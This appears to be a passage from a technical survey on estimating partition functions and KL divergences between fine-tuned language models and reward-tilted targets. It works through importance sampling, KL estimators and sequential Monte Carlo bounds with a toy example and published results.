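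Estimating Z can take far more samples than sampling from the target. Even when the ratio p/q is bounded by a small constant, estimation takes on the order of 1/ε² samples because it has to average away noise, while sampling needs only about log(1/ε). At ε = 0.01, these are 10,000 and 4.6, ignoring constants. Block and Shetty explain that estimation depends on the whole coverage curve, while sampling depends on a single point of it. In many classical counting problems, by contrast, sampling and counting are about equally hard.

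The toy example behaves the same way, even with a simpler procedure that draws 50 responses from π and selects one at random with probability proportional to its weight. Over many repetitions, this procedure selects the fourth response about 18% of the time, compared with 25% under the target, and the total variation distance between its output distribution and the target is about 0.07. The estimate of Z from the same 50 draws has a relative standard error of 34%.

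### Estimates made during training

Distribution-matching methods need Z during training, and an evaluator can use their solutions too. Z does not depend on the trained model, so every batch estimates the same number. In the GPT-2 comparison, Korbak and colleagues therefore kept a running average of all the estimates since the start of training. With 512 texts per batch and 4,500 steps, the final value uses about 2.3 million texts. The proposal starts as the base model and improves during training, because the algorithm replaces it with the current trained model whenever that model has a lower estimated forward KL. However, the average gives early batches from a poor proposal the same weight as later ones.

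The reported results allow a rough check. With a filter, the untrained base model has no shape error, so its forward KL should be minus the logarithm of its pass rate. On the science word list, the reported pass rate of 0.06 implies a forward KL of 2.81 nats, and the reported value is 2.79. The figures for the politics list agree equally well. For positive sentiment, the pass rate of 0.17 implies 1.77 nats, but the reported forward KL is 2.06, which implies a pass rate of 0.13. Either figure could be wrong, but the discrepancy of 0.29 nats is larger than some of the differences between methods in that comparison.

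A single running average is not enough when there are many prompts, because each prompt has its own Z. For translation, summarization and code tasks, Korbak and colleagues estimated a separate Z for each prompt from 32 or 64 samples of the current model. They compared this with using one shared running average, which biases the gradient. The difference was greatest in a translation task where the model had to write number words as digits. Separate estimates raised the pass rate from 0.6% to about 70% and nearly halved the average forward KL, performing far better than the shared average. The gap was smaller on tasks where Z varied less between prompts.

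At the start of that translation task, 32 samples for a typical prompt would usually contain no passing text. With a 0.6% pass rate on every prompt, this happens 82% of the time, and more often if the rate varies between prompts. Training can overcome this, because prompts that do yield a passing text improve the model, and later samples then pass more often. But a measurement made at the start would be wrong for most prompts.

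Kruszewski and colleagues estimated Z from only four samples per problem, which their training step already needed. They set a floor of 0.0001 on Z and capped the training signal at 10. When they repeated the training with Z computed in advance from 128 base-model samples per problem, they found no clear advantage.

Four samples may still give a poor estimate of Z. The training signal for a response is the ratio p(x)/π(x) raised to the power 1 − α, compared with the average for other responses to the same problem. Apart from the cap, an error in Z multiplies the signals for all responses to a problem by the same factor, so it changes how much that problem counts in the update but not which responses the update favours. At α = 0.999, a tenfold error in Z changes the signal by only 0.2%, but at α = 0.25 the signal changes by a factor of 5.6. In evaluation, however, the same error shifts the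 estimated divergence by 2.3 nats whatever the training method was.

### Freezing the estimate before training

*DISA* moves the whole estimation to before training. It trains the model to minimize the square of

log Z + log π(x) − log a(x) − r(x)/β

which is zero for every text only when π equals the target. FlowRL, an earlier method, learns log Z together with the model from the same loss, so an error in one can distort the other and neither can be checked separately. DISA instead draws eight solutions per prompt from a stronger model, computes an importance-sampling estimate of log Z, and fits a small neural network to predict that estimate from the prompt. It then freezes the network and trains the model.

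DISA's target differs slightly from the one defined earlier because DISA rescales the rewards within each group of samples, which makes the strength of the tilt vary between prompts. DISA also draws its proposal samples with top-p set to 0.95, so strictly speaking the proposal does not cover the target.

Its error analysis starts from the ideal case. With the exact log Z, the target is the only minimizer of the loss. If log Z is off by an amount η that depends only on the prompt, the target remains a point where the gradient vanishes, as long as the training samples come from the current model. It may no longer be the minimum, because the average loss becomes

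E_π[ (log π(x) − log p(x))² ] + 2η · KL(π‖p) + η²

When η is negative, the middle term lowers the loss as the model moves away from the target. η tends to be negative because importance sampling underestimates log Z on average. In DISA's example, the target gives two responses probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and the estimate of log Z is too low by 2. The loss is 4 at the target but 3.63 for a model with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. DISA also proves that errors in the estimate change the loss by at most σ² + 2σ√L, where σ² is the estimate's mean squared error and L is the loss with the exact log Z.

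The evidence for using eight samples is weak. DISA drew 32 solutions for each of about 500 prompts, treated the estimate from all 32 as the truth, and measured how far estimates from smaller subsets differed from it. Going from two samples to eight cut the variance by about 75%, and going to 16 reduced it little further. But the variance of the mean of a subset drawn from a fixed pool of 32 is proportional to 1/M − 1/32, where M is the subset size, so it must fall by 80% between two samples and eight, whatever the quality of the proposal. The test also cannot detect anything missing from the pool. A kind of solution that the proposal produces once in a thousand attempts is absent from 32 draws 97% of the time.

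On six mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with DISA averaged 65.5%, against 64.8% for FlowRL, 49.4% for GRPO and 29.7% before training. The 0.7-point lead over FlowRL is too small to show that DISA is better, since DISA averaged 61.3% with the same model and benchmarks in a separate comparison with supervised fine-tuning. The results do support the claim that a frozen Z can work about as well as a learned one.

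The results also depend heavily on the proposal. The main run used a 235-billion-parameter model to draw the solutions. With a 4-billion-parameter proposal, the average fell to 37.1%. On coding tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model, strengthening the tilt by raising the reward multiplier from 15 to 20 cut the single-attempt pass rate from 31.8% to 13.75%. DISA attributes both declines to more variable weights, although the stronger tilt also changes the target.

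For the weaker proposal, that explanation fits poorly with another of DISA's measurements. The network that predicts log Z reached a mean squared error of about 0.005 on held-out prompts with either proposal. The network can't predict random noise in the held-out estimates from the prompt, so its error can't be lower than that noise allows. Unless DISA rescaled the estimates before fitting, their noise was therefore at most about 0.07 nats, too little to explain a loss of 28 points. An error shared across prompts would fit better, because a proposal that misses the same kinds of solution every time gives estimates of log Z that are consistently too low but still easy to predict.

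## Computing the KL divergence to the target in both directions

With an estimate of log Z, an evaluator can compute the KL divergence between the trained model and the target in either direction without drawing text from the target. The two directions use the samples differently, and they have different errors when the samples miss some possible outputs.

### Assembling the reverse KL

As derived earlier, the reverse KL has three parts:

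KL(π‖p) = KL(π‖a) − E_π[r(x)]/β + log Z

The first two are averages over the trained model's own texts. For each text, the evaluator computes its log-probability under π and under a, and its reward. The third part needs samples from a proposal that covers the target, such as the base model. In the four-response example, the parts have these values:

| Part | Value | Samples from | Standard error, 50 samples |
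|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖a) | 0.521 | Trained model | 0.15 |
| E_π[r]/β | 0.693 | Trained model | 0.10 |
| log Z | 0.470 | Base model | 0.11 |

The result is 0.521 − 0.693 + 0.470 = 0.298, as before.

The first two parts should come from the same samples, because their errors partly cancel. Texts that training has made much more likely tend to have high rewards, so a sample that overstates one part usually overstates the other. In the example, the difference between the two parts has a standard error of 0.07, smaller than that of either part alone. If the model matches the target exactly, the errors cancel completely, because log(π(x)/a(x)) − r(x)/β equals −log Z for every text, and a single sample gives the exact difference. With 50 samples from each model, the standard error of the reverse KL is about 0.13, and most of it comes from log Z.

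With a filtered target, one failing text makes the result infinite. The evaluator can instead report the pass rate s of the trained model and the reverse KL of π₊, the trained model restricted to passing texts:

KL(π₊‖p) = E_π₊[log(π(x)/a(x))] − log s + log Z

Here Z is the base model's pass rate. The average runs over the trained model's passing texts only.

### The forward KL from weighted samples

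The forward KL averages over texts from the target, which the evaluator usually can't draw. Importance weights convert this into an average over the trained model's texts. With w(x) = P(x)/π(x), the ratio p(x)/π(x) equals w(x)/Z, and so

KL(p‖π) = Σ p(x) · log( p(x)/π(x) )
= Σ π(x) · (w(x)/Z) · log( w(x)/Z )
= E_π[w · log w]/Z − log Z

The last line uses the fact that the average weight is Z.

In the example, the weights of the four responses are 1.6, 1.6, 0.82 and 40, and the values of w · log w are 0.75, 0.75, −0.17 and 147.6. Their average under π is 1.770. Dividing by 1.6 gives 1.106, and subtracting 0.470 gives 0.636. The fourth response contributes 1.476 of the 1.770, although it appears only once in a hundred draws.

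This makes the forward KL much noisier than the reverse KL. With 50 samples from π, its standard error is nominally 0.58, almost as large as the divergence itself. Samples from the base model work better here. They use the same idea with a different weight:

KL(p‖π) = E_a[ e^{r(x)/β} · log( P(x)/π(x) ) ]/Z − log Z

The standard error with 50 base samples is 0.31. Getting it down to 0.05 would take about 1,900.

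If the estimate uses only the trained model's samples, and Z comes from those same N samples, the estimated forward KL also cannot exceed log N, which it reaches when a single text carries all the weight. With 512 samples the limit is 6.2 nats. The forward KL of 140 nats reported for REINFORCE in the GPT-2 comparison could not have come from REINFORCE's own samples in this way. Estimates from base samples have no such limit, because log(P(x)/π(x)) grows without bound as the trained model's probability for a text approaches zero.

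### A sample that misses a response

The earlier calculation of Z showed that 61% of 50-sample runs from π miss the fourth response. If a run misses it and contains the other three in their usual proportions, the estimate of Z is 1.21. Using that estimate in both formulas gives a reverse KL of 0.055 and a forward KL of 0.053. The true values are 0.298 and 0.636.

Both figures leave out the fourth response, so they would be correct if only the first three responses existed. The target and the trained model are fairly close on those three. The two estimates also agree, which an evaluator could easily mistake for confirmation that they are accurate.

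Estimating Z separately fixes the reverse KL estimate but not the forward one. If base samples give the correct value of 1.6, the same flawed run gives a reverse KL of 0.333, close to the truth. The reverse KL averages over the model's own texts, so once Z is right, leaving out a text that the model rarely produces hardly matters. The forward KL estimate is −0.284, and since a KL divergence can't be negative, the evaluator can at least tell that some of the target is missing.

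The same mistake affects total variation distance less. This distance is half the average of |w/Z − 1| over samples from π, and the flawed run gives 0.16 when the true value is 0.24. Because the distance can't exceed 1, missing a text can't lower the estimate much unless that text has a large share of the target.

### Estimating the KL from the base

KL(π‖a) can be estimated without Z, and developers often monitor it during training, so its estimators are the most studied. The plain estimator is the average of log(π(x)/a(x)) over texts sampled from π. It is right on average, but individual values can be negative because some sampled texts are more likely under the base model a than under π. In the example, three of the four responses have negative values, and an average of ten samples is below zero about 8% of the time, although the true divergence is 0.521.

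Two alternatives avoid negative values. Write δ for log(π(x)/a(x)). The estimators, usually called k1, k2 and k3, are

- k1 = δ
- k2 = δ²/2
- k3 = δ + e^{−δ} − 1

The first, k1, is the plain estimator. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that OpenAI used k1 in aligning InstructGPT and that DeepSeek-Math used k3. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) reports that the reasoning model Kimi k1.5 used k2 in its training update, and explains that k2 approximates the KL only when the two models are nearly equal. In the example, k2 averages 0.70, about a third too high.

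The third estimator, k3, adds e^{−δ} − 1 to k1. This term equals a(x)/π(x) − 1 and averages to zero over texts from π, so the estimate stays unbiased, and every value becomes non-negative. In the example, it also reduces the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate from 1.06 to 0.70. But a(x)/π(x) is very large for texts that are likely under the base model and very unlikely under the trained model, so k3 is least reliable when training has dropped a mode. If the trained model gave the fourth response a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, with the difference going to the third, the standard deviation of k3 would rise to about 10, while that of k1 would stay near 1.

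Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) measured this in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, using a GPT-2 model that they had fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. They used 512 prompts of two to eight tokens and drew 4,000 texts for each. The standard deviations below are for the average over all prompts.

| Estimator | Mean | Standard deviation, 1 sample per prompt | Standard deviation, 10 samples per prompt |
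|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (k1) | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| k3 | 6.28 | 2.54 | 0.79 |
| k3 with a fitted coefficient | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 6.76 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The k3 estimates vary about 16 times as much as the plain ones. The instability is worst for neutral and negative prompts, which the original model would often continue with a negative review but the fine-tuned model rarely does. Estimating the coefficient on the added term, instead of setting it to 1, removes the instability but gives no visible improvement over plain sampling.

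The low mean of k3 is odd for an unbiased estimator. Amini and colleagues attribute it to numerical instability, but texts missing from the sample would have the same effect. If a sample contains none of the texts that training suppressed, a(x)/π(x) averages less than 1, and the term that k3 adds to the plain estimator is negative on average. This can lower the estimate by at most 1 nat. The observed shortfalls, 0.48 in the original experiment and 0.22 in a later reproduction, are within that range.

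### Summing exactly over the next token

The Rao-Blackwellized estimator in the last row of the table takes advantage of how language models write. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between two models is a sum over positions of the expected divergence between their next-token distributions. The plain estimator samples a token at each position and records a single log-ratio. But both models compute probabilities for the whole vocabulary at that position, so the divergence between the two next-token distributions can be summed exactly:

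Σ_y π(y | x_{<t}) · log( π(y | x_{<t}) / a(y | x_{<t}) )

where x_{<t} is the text before position t. The estimator samples a text from π, computes this sum at every position, and adds up the results. Only the choice of openings is left to chance. Each term is a KL divergence, so the total can't be negative.

*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) reproduced the film-review experiment and found that the standard deviation of one sample fell from 3.32 with plain sampling to 2.05. The number of texts needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so plain sampling would need about 2.6 times as many. These standard deviations are roughly twenty times those in the table, probably because the original experiment averaged over 512 prompts, which divides the standard deviation by about 23.

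Amini and colleagues also present a proof that their estimator never has a larger variance than the plain one, but this is false in general. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* gives a counterexample with texts of two tokens, and the following pair of models produces the values it reports. The first model starts with A or B with equal probability, while the second gives A a probability of 1/4 and B 3/4. After A, the models give the same probabilities for the second token. After B, the first model always writes a particular token, to which the second gives a probability of 1/3. The log-ratio is log 2 for texts starting with A and log(2/3) + log 3 = log 2 for texts starting with B, so the plain estimator gives the exact answer, 0.693, from any sample. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator gives 0.144 if the first token is A and 1.242 if it is B.

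Summing exactly reduces the variance at each position, but it can remove cancellation between positions. This cancellation seems to be small in real language models, so the film-review results are a better guide to practice than the counterexample. The same paper also fits a coefficient that sets how much of the correction to apply, which lowers the standard deviation slightly further, to 1.90.

A similar loss can occur when an evaluator uses the Rao-Blackwellized estimator inside the reverse KL. If the four responses in the toy example are treated as single tokens, the exact sum gives KL(π‖a) without error, but the reward still has to be sampled. Its standard error is 0.10, which is larger than the 0.07 that plain sampling gives for the two parts together. The difference grows near the target, where the plain estimator's errors cancel completely. Exact sums are therefore most useful when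 the KL from the base is the quantity of interest, and less useful when it is one part of a small distance to the target.

The exact sum adds little computation, because sampling already computes the next-token probabilities, but memory is a greater concern. With a vocabulary of 200,000, a text of 1,000 tokens requires 200 million log-probabilities from each model. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) reduces the memory needed with a top-k estimator. It sums exactly over the k tokens most likely under the model being sampled, then draws one token from the remaining tail and multiplies its contribution by the tail's total probability. The tail token keeps the estimate unbiased, and the variance is lower than with sampling alone.

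Leaving out the tail would introduce an error. In the toy example, summing over only the three most likely responses gives 0.544, while the true value is 0.521. The omitted term is negative because the fourth response is less likely under π than under a. With real vocabularies, the tail at one position may be tiny, but the error accumulates over the text.

### Sampling settings, length and prompts

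All of these formulas assume that the samples come from the distribution whose probabilities the evaluator uses, but common sampling settings break this assumption. The sampling temperature, a decoding setting unrelated to β, divides the model's log-probabilities before the softmax, and values below 1 sharpen the distribution towards tokens that are already likely. If the four responses are single tokens, sampling at temperature 0.5 and averaging log(π(x)/a(x)) gives 0.88 instead of 0.52. This average combines samples from the sharpened model with probabilities from the original, so it is not the divergence of either model.

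An evaluator measuring π should sample at temperature 1 from the whole vocabulary. To evaluate the system as users encounter it, with a lower temperature or top-p truncation, the evaluator can recompute the probabilities under those settings. But truncation gives some texts a probability of zero, so the forward KL from the target to the truncated system is usually infinite, while the reverse KL stays finite.

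The same mismatch arises during training, when samples come from a slightly older version of the model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects k3 by multiplying it by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability under the older model. An evaluator can avoid the mismatch by sampling from the final model.

Units can cause similar confusion, because the divergences here are for whole texts and grow with length. A KL of 6 nats is 0.15 nats per token for a text of 40 tokens and 0.006 for one of 1,000. Rewards and log Z are defined for whole texts, so a per-token KL can't be used in the three-part formula. Multiplying it by the average length doesn't always recover the total. Suppose half of a model's texts have 10 tokens and a log-ratio of 1, and half have 1,000 tokens and a log-ratio of 10. The KL is 5.5 nats, but averaging the per-token ratios gives 0.055, and multiplying that by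 the average length of 505 gives about 28.

Stopping both models after a fixed number of tokens leaves out the divergence at later positions. That divergence is never negative, so a measurement with a limit of 40 tokens is at most as large as one without a limit. If the reward is defined only for finished texts, the evaluator also needs a rule for texts cut off by the limit.

With many prompts, evaluators usually report the average divergence. One response per prompt can be enough to estimate the average KL between two models, because errors on individual prompts average out. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) uses this method. The reward term can be estimated the same way.

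Estimating log Z requires many samples per prompt, even where one per prompt is enough for everything else. With one response per prompt, the estimate averages the logarithms of single weights, which has the bias already described. Pooling the weights from all prompts instead estimates the logarithm of the average Z, which is always at least the average of log Z. For example, if the base model passes a filter 0.1% of the time on one prompt and 50% on another, the average of log Z is −3.80 but the logarithm of the average Z is −1.38, so the pooled estimate would make the reverse KL 2.4 nats too large.

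### Ranking models without Z

Comparing two trained models is easier than measuring either one. If both have the same target, log Z is the same for both and cancels:

KL(π₁‖p) − KL(π₂‖p) = KL(π₁‖a) − KL(π₂‖a) − ( E_π₁[r] − E_π₂[r] )/β

Equivalently, the evaluator can score each model by the penalized objective J divided by β, which is the average of log w over the model's own samples. This score is E_π[r]/β − KL(π‖a) = log Z − KL(π‖p), so a higher score means a lower reverse KL. In the four-response example, the trained model scores 0.172 and the untrained base model scores 0.277, so the evaluator can tell without knowing Z that the base model is closer to the target by 0.105 nats.

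The scores do not show how close either model is to the target, because adding 5 to log Z would add 5 to both distances and leave the scores unchanged. The evaluator knows only that log Z is at least the best observed score, since KL divergence is never negative, and at most the highest possible reward divided by β. In the example, these bounds put the base model's reverse KL between 0 and 1.11. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the upper bound on log Z would be 10, which is too loose for most purposes.

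The comparison also requires the same base model, reward, β and prompts for both models. Changing β changes the target, so a higher score at a smaller β does not mean a better approximation. In the forward direction, Z cancels only partly. The difference between two forward KLs is the average of log(π₂(x)/π₁(x)) under the target, which has no log Z term, but the evaluator still has to divide by an estimate of Z to compute that average.

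*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun et al., 2025) uses this kind of score to compare sampling algorithms that make a language model satisfy constraints, such as correct SQL syntax or Python code that runs without errors. Each target is the base model's distribution multiplied by functions that rate how well a text meets the constraints. Z differs between problems, so the paper compares scores only within a single problem.

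Their algorithms generate several candidate texts, weight them, and choose one with probability proportional to its weight. Nobody can easily compute the probability that such an algorithm outputs a given text, because many different sets of candidates could lead to it. Loula and colleagues therefore use a lower bound on the score, the expected logarithm of the candidates' average weight:

E[ log( (w₁ + … + w_K)/K ) ] ≤ log Z − KL(output‖p)

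The proof treats the set of candidates and the choice among them as one random draw. It compares this draw with an idealized process in which the chosen text comes from the target and the others come from the proposal. The log-ratio between the two processes simplifies to the logarithm of the average weight divided by Z. The KL between the complete processes is at least as large as the KL between the chosen texts alone, which gives the bound.

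In the toy example, drawing ten responses from the base model and choosing one by weight reduces the reverse KL from 0.193 to at most 0.028. A single response gives a lower bound on log Z of 0.277, and the ten-response procedure raises it to 0.442. Subtracting each bound from log Z, which is 0.470, gives the two KL figures.

With hard constraints, all the candidates may fail, which would make the divergence infinite. To avoid this, Loula and colleagues treat the algorithm as if it restarted until a candidate passed, and adjust the score for how often a run succeeds. This adjustment is the same as the −log s term in the formula for π₊.

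They ran each algorithm 100 times, with ten candidates, on one representative problem in each of four domains. Algorithms that corrected for the distortion caused by masking forbidden tokens scored significantly higher in all four. Resampling, which abandons unpromising partial texts and copies promising ones, raised the score further for Python code and inferring a planning goal, but made no significant difference for SQL or designing molecules.

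They conclude that better approximation explains better task performance, but the molecule results fit this poorly. Resampling raised the average quality of the molecules from 0.404 to 0.577 without significantly changing the score. Resampling may have improved the score on other problems, but the comparison used only one problem per domain. The scores are also lower bounds, so part of any difference between two algorithms may come from one bound being looser.

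### One target, four divergences

In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023), Go, Korbak and colleagues made the largest early comparison of training divergences. They held the target fixed, whereas earlier experiments had often changed it along with the training method. They trained separate models to minimize the forward KL, the reverse KL, the total variation distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which adds the KL divergences of p and π from their average. They then used importance sampling to estimate all four divergences for every model, wherever these were finite.

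The main experiment with a scalar reward used GPT-2 small to generate texts of up to 40 tokens. The reward was log φ(x), where φ(x) is a classifier's probability that the text is positive, and β was 0.1. The tilt e^{r/β} is therefore φ(x)¹⁰, which is about 930 times larger for a text with φ(x) = 0.99 than for one with φ(x) = 0.5.

The model trained on the reverse KL, which is equivalent to KL-penalized reinforcement learning, reached by far the lowest reverse KL and the highest average φ, but it failed to reduce the other three divergences. The other models reduced all four, and the Jensen–Shannon model did best overall. An evaluator who looked only at the reward and the reverse KL would have chosen the reverse-KL model.

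Sampling error is unlikely to explain this result. If the estimates relied on each model's own samples, a collapsed model would look closer to the target than it was, because its samples would miss parts of the target. That error would favour the reverse-KL model. The reverse-KL model's texts were also more alike, with a Self-BLEU of 0.70 against 0.62 to 0.65 for the others.

However, training a model to minimize a divergence does not guarantee that it will achieve the lowest value of that divergence. Go and colleagues also trained models to include a particular word, such as "amazing" or "restaurant", using both filtered and tilted targets. The reverse KL to the filtered targets was infinite, so they could neither train on it nor measure it. Across these tasks, the model trained on the forward KL had a worse forward KL than the models trained on the other divergences.

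The training signals may explain this. Training on a sampled text raises or lowers that text's probability by an amount that depends on p(x)/π(x). The table gives the signal for a text that the model produces too rarely and for one that it produces too often.

| Training divergence | Signal when p/π = 25 | Signal when p/π = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 25 | 0.01 |
| Reverse KL | 3.2 | −4.6 |
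| Total variation | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 2.6 | −0.7 |

Adding a constant to every signal does not change the average update, so the spread of the signals matters more than their sign. The forward KL gives rare texts a very large signal, which makes training noisy unless the batches are huge. The reverse KL pushes the model away from texts that are unlikely under the target, which sometimes reduces variety. The total variation signal takes only two values, so it remains noisy even when the model is close to the target. The Jensen–Shannon signal is moderate in both directions.

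These differences could also have arisen because GPT-2 small could not represent the targets. To test this, Go and colleagues took a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on film reviews and trained it to match the original GPT-2, which has the same architecture, so an exact match was possible. Training on the forward KL was again slow, and the total variation distance increased. The reverse-KL model lost variety at first but later recovered and converged to the target. The limits of GPT-2 small may therefore partly explain the collapse in the sentiment task, but the forward KL is noisy even when the model can represent the target.

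They also checked their running estimates of Z against a known value. When the reward is 0 or 1, Z equals 1 − s + s · e^{1/β}, where s is the base model's pass rate. The estimates converged to this value for all four training methods, and using it in place of the estimates made no significant difference to the trained models.

Go and colleagues plotted each model's alignment score, such as its average φ, against the entropy of its texts. The reverse-KL models had high alignment and low diversity, and the forward-KL models had the opposite. In every task plotted, no other model beat the Jensen–Shannon models on both measures. In the sentiment task, the ordering of the methods stayed the same as model size increased from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

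This frontier shows the trade-off between alignment and diversity, but not the distance to the target. The target has its own alignment score and entropy, so it is a single point on the plot, and a model can move away from it by becoming more diverse. The separate divergence estimates are better evidence that the Jensen–Shannon models approximated their targets well.

Two later studies, both described above, extend this comparison. Kruszewski and colleagues covered the range between the forward and reverse KL on a much larger model but did not estimate the divergences. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* used texts short enough to compute the divergences exactly.

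## Bounding the error from above and below with sequential Monte Carlo

As the four-response example showed, an estimate of log Z doesn't reveal whether its samples have missed part of the target. Comparing it with a second estimator's result is a weak check. In *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015) mention a colleague's observation that very different algorithms can agree, with apparent confidence, on a value far from the truth.

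Grosse and colleagues propose estimating log Z twice, once with a method that tends to come out too low and once with one that tends to come out too high. If the two results agree, the true value is probably close to both. The low estimate is easy to get, since the logarithm of an unbiased estimate of Z is too low on average. The high estimate is harder because it requires ruling out likely texts that the sampler missed, whereas finding some texts that are likely under the target is enough for a lower bound. Grosse and colleagues get the upper bound by starting from an exact sample of the target. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models.

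### Building texts step by step

Plain importance sampling writes K complete texts and weights them at the end, so it spends as much computation on texts that went wrong early as on promising ones. Sequential Monte Carlo weights the texts while it writes them. It starts with K copies of the prompt and repeats three steps for every token:

1. Extend each partial text by one token drawn from the proposal q.
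2. Weight each partial text by how much the new token has improved its prospects.
3. Resample by drawing K partial texts, with replacement, in proportion to their weights. This copies promising texts and drops unpromising ones.

The prospects come from a twist function ψ, which gives each partial text a positive number that predicts the value of e^{r/β} when the text is finished. The weight at step t is

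w_t = a(x_t | x_{<t}) / q(x_t | x_{<t}) · ψ_t(x_{1:t}) / ψ_{t−1}(x_{1:t−1})

where ψ₀ = 1. The first ratio corrects for drawing the token from q instead of the base model. At the last token, the actual value of e^{r/β} replaces the twist. The estimate of Z is the average weight at each step, multiplied over all steps.

Suppose the four responses in the toy example are each two tokens long, with the first two starting with A and the last two with B. The base model starts with A 80% of the time. Accurate twists are 1 for A and 4 for B. If the base model generates ten first tokens, eight A and two B, the average weight is (8 · 1 + 2 · 4)/10 = 1.6. Resampling then makes the two openings equally common on average, as they are under the target. The second token doesn't change these values, so all the weights at that step are 1 and the estimate of Z is 1.6.

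Bad twists make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, because each twist multiplies the weight at one step and divides it at the next. With twists of 4 for A and 1 for B, the same ten texts have an average first weight of 3.4. Weights of 1/4 and 4 at the second step bring the average back to 1.6, but only if resampling keeps some texts that start with B, and in 55% of cases it keeps none.

Resampling adds randomness, so practitioners often skip it while the weights are still fairly even. Loula and colleagues resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, such as a third of the number of texts. When generating Python, they also extend each text by a whole line instead of a single token, which makes the partial programs easier to compare.

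### Where the twists come from

The best possible twist is the average of e^{r/β} over the base model's own completions of the partial text:

ψ*_t(x_{1:t}) = E_a[ e^{r(x)/β} | x_{1:t} ]

Multiplying ψ* by the base model's probability of the opening gives the target's probability of the opening, up to the factor Z. Computing ψ* exactly is therefore as hard as finding the target's next-token probabilities, which can be intractable even when the reward is easy to compute. In reinforcement learning, β · log ψ* is called the soft value function, a prediction of future reward that accounts for the KL penalty.

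Twists can also improve the proposal. Zhao and colleagues draw each token from a twist-induced proposal, with probability proportional to a(x_t | x_{<t}) · ψ_t(x_{1:t}). This proposal requires a network that outputs a twist for every possible next token at once. With perfect twists, it draws exactly from the target. The first weight is then the partition function Z and all later weights are 1, so a single sampled text gives Z exactly.

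Zhao and colleagues train the twists with a method they call contrastive twist learning. For each length t, it reduces the forward KL from the target's distribution over t-token openings to the distribution that the twists imply. Each update raises the twist on openings of target texts and lowers it on openings that are already likely under the current twists. When exact target texts are too rare for training, the method uses importance-weighted samples instead. Loula and colleagues write the checks by hand instead of training them. For an unfinished Python program, they run the complete statements and look for errors. This works only if a partial text is enough to tell whether the full text will fail.

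### A bound on each side

An ordinary run follows the usual procedure and produces Ẑ, an estimate of Z. The upper bound requires a seeded run, which includes one exact sample from the target among its K texts and generates the other K − 1 as usual. Each resampling step keeps at least one copy of the exact sample's opening and may make more if its weight is high.

The derivation is shortest without intermediate resampling. An ordinary run draws K texts from q and then chooses text k with probability w_k/(w₁ + … + w_K). A seeded run picks a position k at random, puts the exact sample there, and fills the other positions from q. The other texts have the same probability either way, so for any given set of texts and choice k, the ratio of the two probabilities is

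seeded / ordinary = [ p(x_k)/K ] / [ q(x_k) · w_k/(w₁ + … + w_K) ] = Ẑ/Z

The last step uses p(x_k)/q(x_k) = w_k/Z. Taking logarithms and averaging over each kind of run gives

E_ordinary[log Ẑ] = log Z − KL(ordinary‖seeded)

E_seeded[log Ẑ] = log Z + KL(seeded‖ordinary)

The first average is the lower bound used earlier to score samplers, and the second is an upper bound. Zhao and colleagues prove that the same ratio holds with resampling at every step, which extends both bounds to sequential Monte Carlo.

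The gap between the bounds also measures the sampler. In an ordinary run the chosen text is the sampler's output, and in a seeded run it is an exact target sample. Ignoring the other texts cannot increase a KL divergence, so

upper bound − lower bound ≥ KL(output‖p) + KL(p‖output)

The table shows the bounds for the four-response example, where log Z is 0.470, using plain importance sampling with each of the two proposals.

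| K | Base model, lower | Base model, upper | Trained model, lower | Trained model, upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.277 | 0.693 | 0.172 | 1.106 |
| 10 | 0.442 | 0.498 | 0.327 | 0.662 |
| 50 | 0.464 | 0.476 | 0.420 | 0.523 |

With K = 1, the procedure returns its only sample from the proposal, so the inequality becomes an equality. The trained model's gap of 0.934 is the sum of its reverse KL, 0.298, and forward KL, 0.636. An evaluator with enough exact target samples can therefore measure this sum without knowing Z, by averaging log(P(x)/π(x)) over the target samples and subtracting its average over the model's samples.

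With larger K, the gap describes the whole procedure of drawing K texts and choosing one by weight. At K = 50 the trained model's gap is about 0.10, but increasing K does not bring the model closer to the target. Evaluating the model requires substituting the bounds into the KL formulas. The base model's bounds at K = 50 put the reverse KL between 0.292 and 0.304 and the forward KL between 0.630 and 0.642.

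These figures are averages over many runs, and a single run of each kind can still mislead. The exact sample is the fourth response only a quarter of the time. In 46% of seeded runs with K = 50 and the trained model as proposal, neither the exact sample nor any of the other 49 texts is the fourth response, and log Ẑ comes out near 0.19. If we pair one ordinary run with one seeded run, both miss the fourth response in 28% of pairs, and the gap then looks like zero. Repeating the seeded run with a new exact sample each time quickly fixes this. With 20 exact samples, the chance that none is the fourth response is 0.3%. That chance depends on the response's probability under the target, not under the trained model.

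Grosse and colleagues show that the probability of a single ordinary run overestimating log Z by more than b nats is below e^{−b}, and that the same bound applies to a single seeded run underestimating it by more than b nats. For b = 3, the bound is about 5%. They consider an error of a few nats insignificant when comparing statistical models of a whole dataset, but it would be far too large for comparing language models whose divergences differ by a few tenths of a nat.

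### Where exact target samples come from

For a filtered target, any base-model text that passes the filter is an exact sample from the target. If the tilt is itself a probability φ(x), such as a classifier's probability that a review has one star, the evaluator can keep each base-model text with probability φ(x). Both methods are rejection sampling, and the share of texts kept also estimates Z. Collecting 2,000 exact samples this way gives log Z to within about 0.02 nats, so the two-sided bounds mainly serve as a check on the sampler. The bounds help more when exact samples are few.

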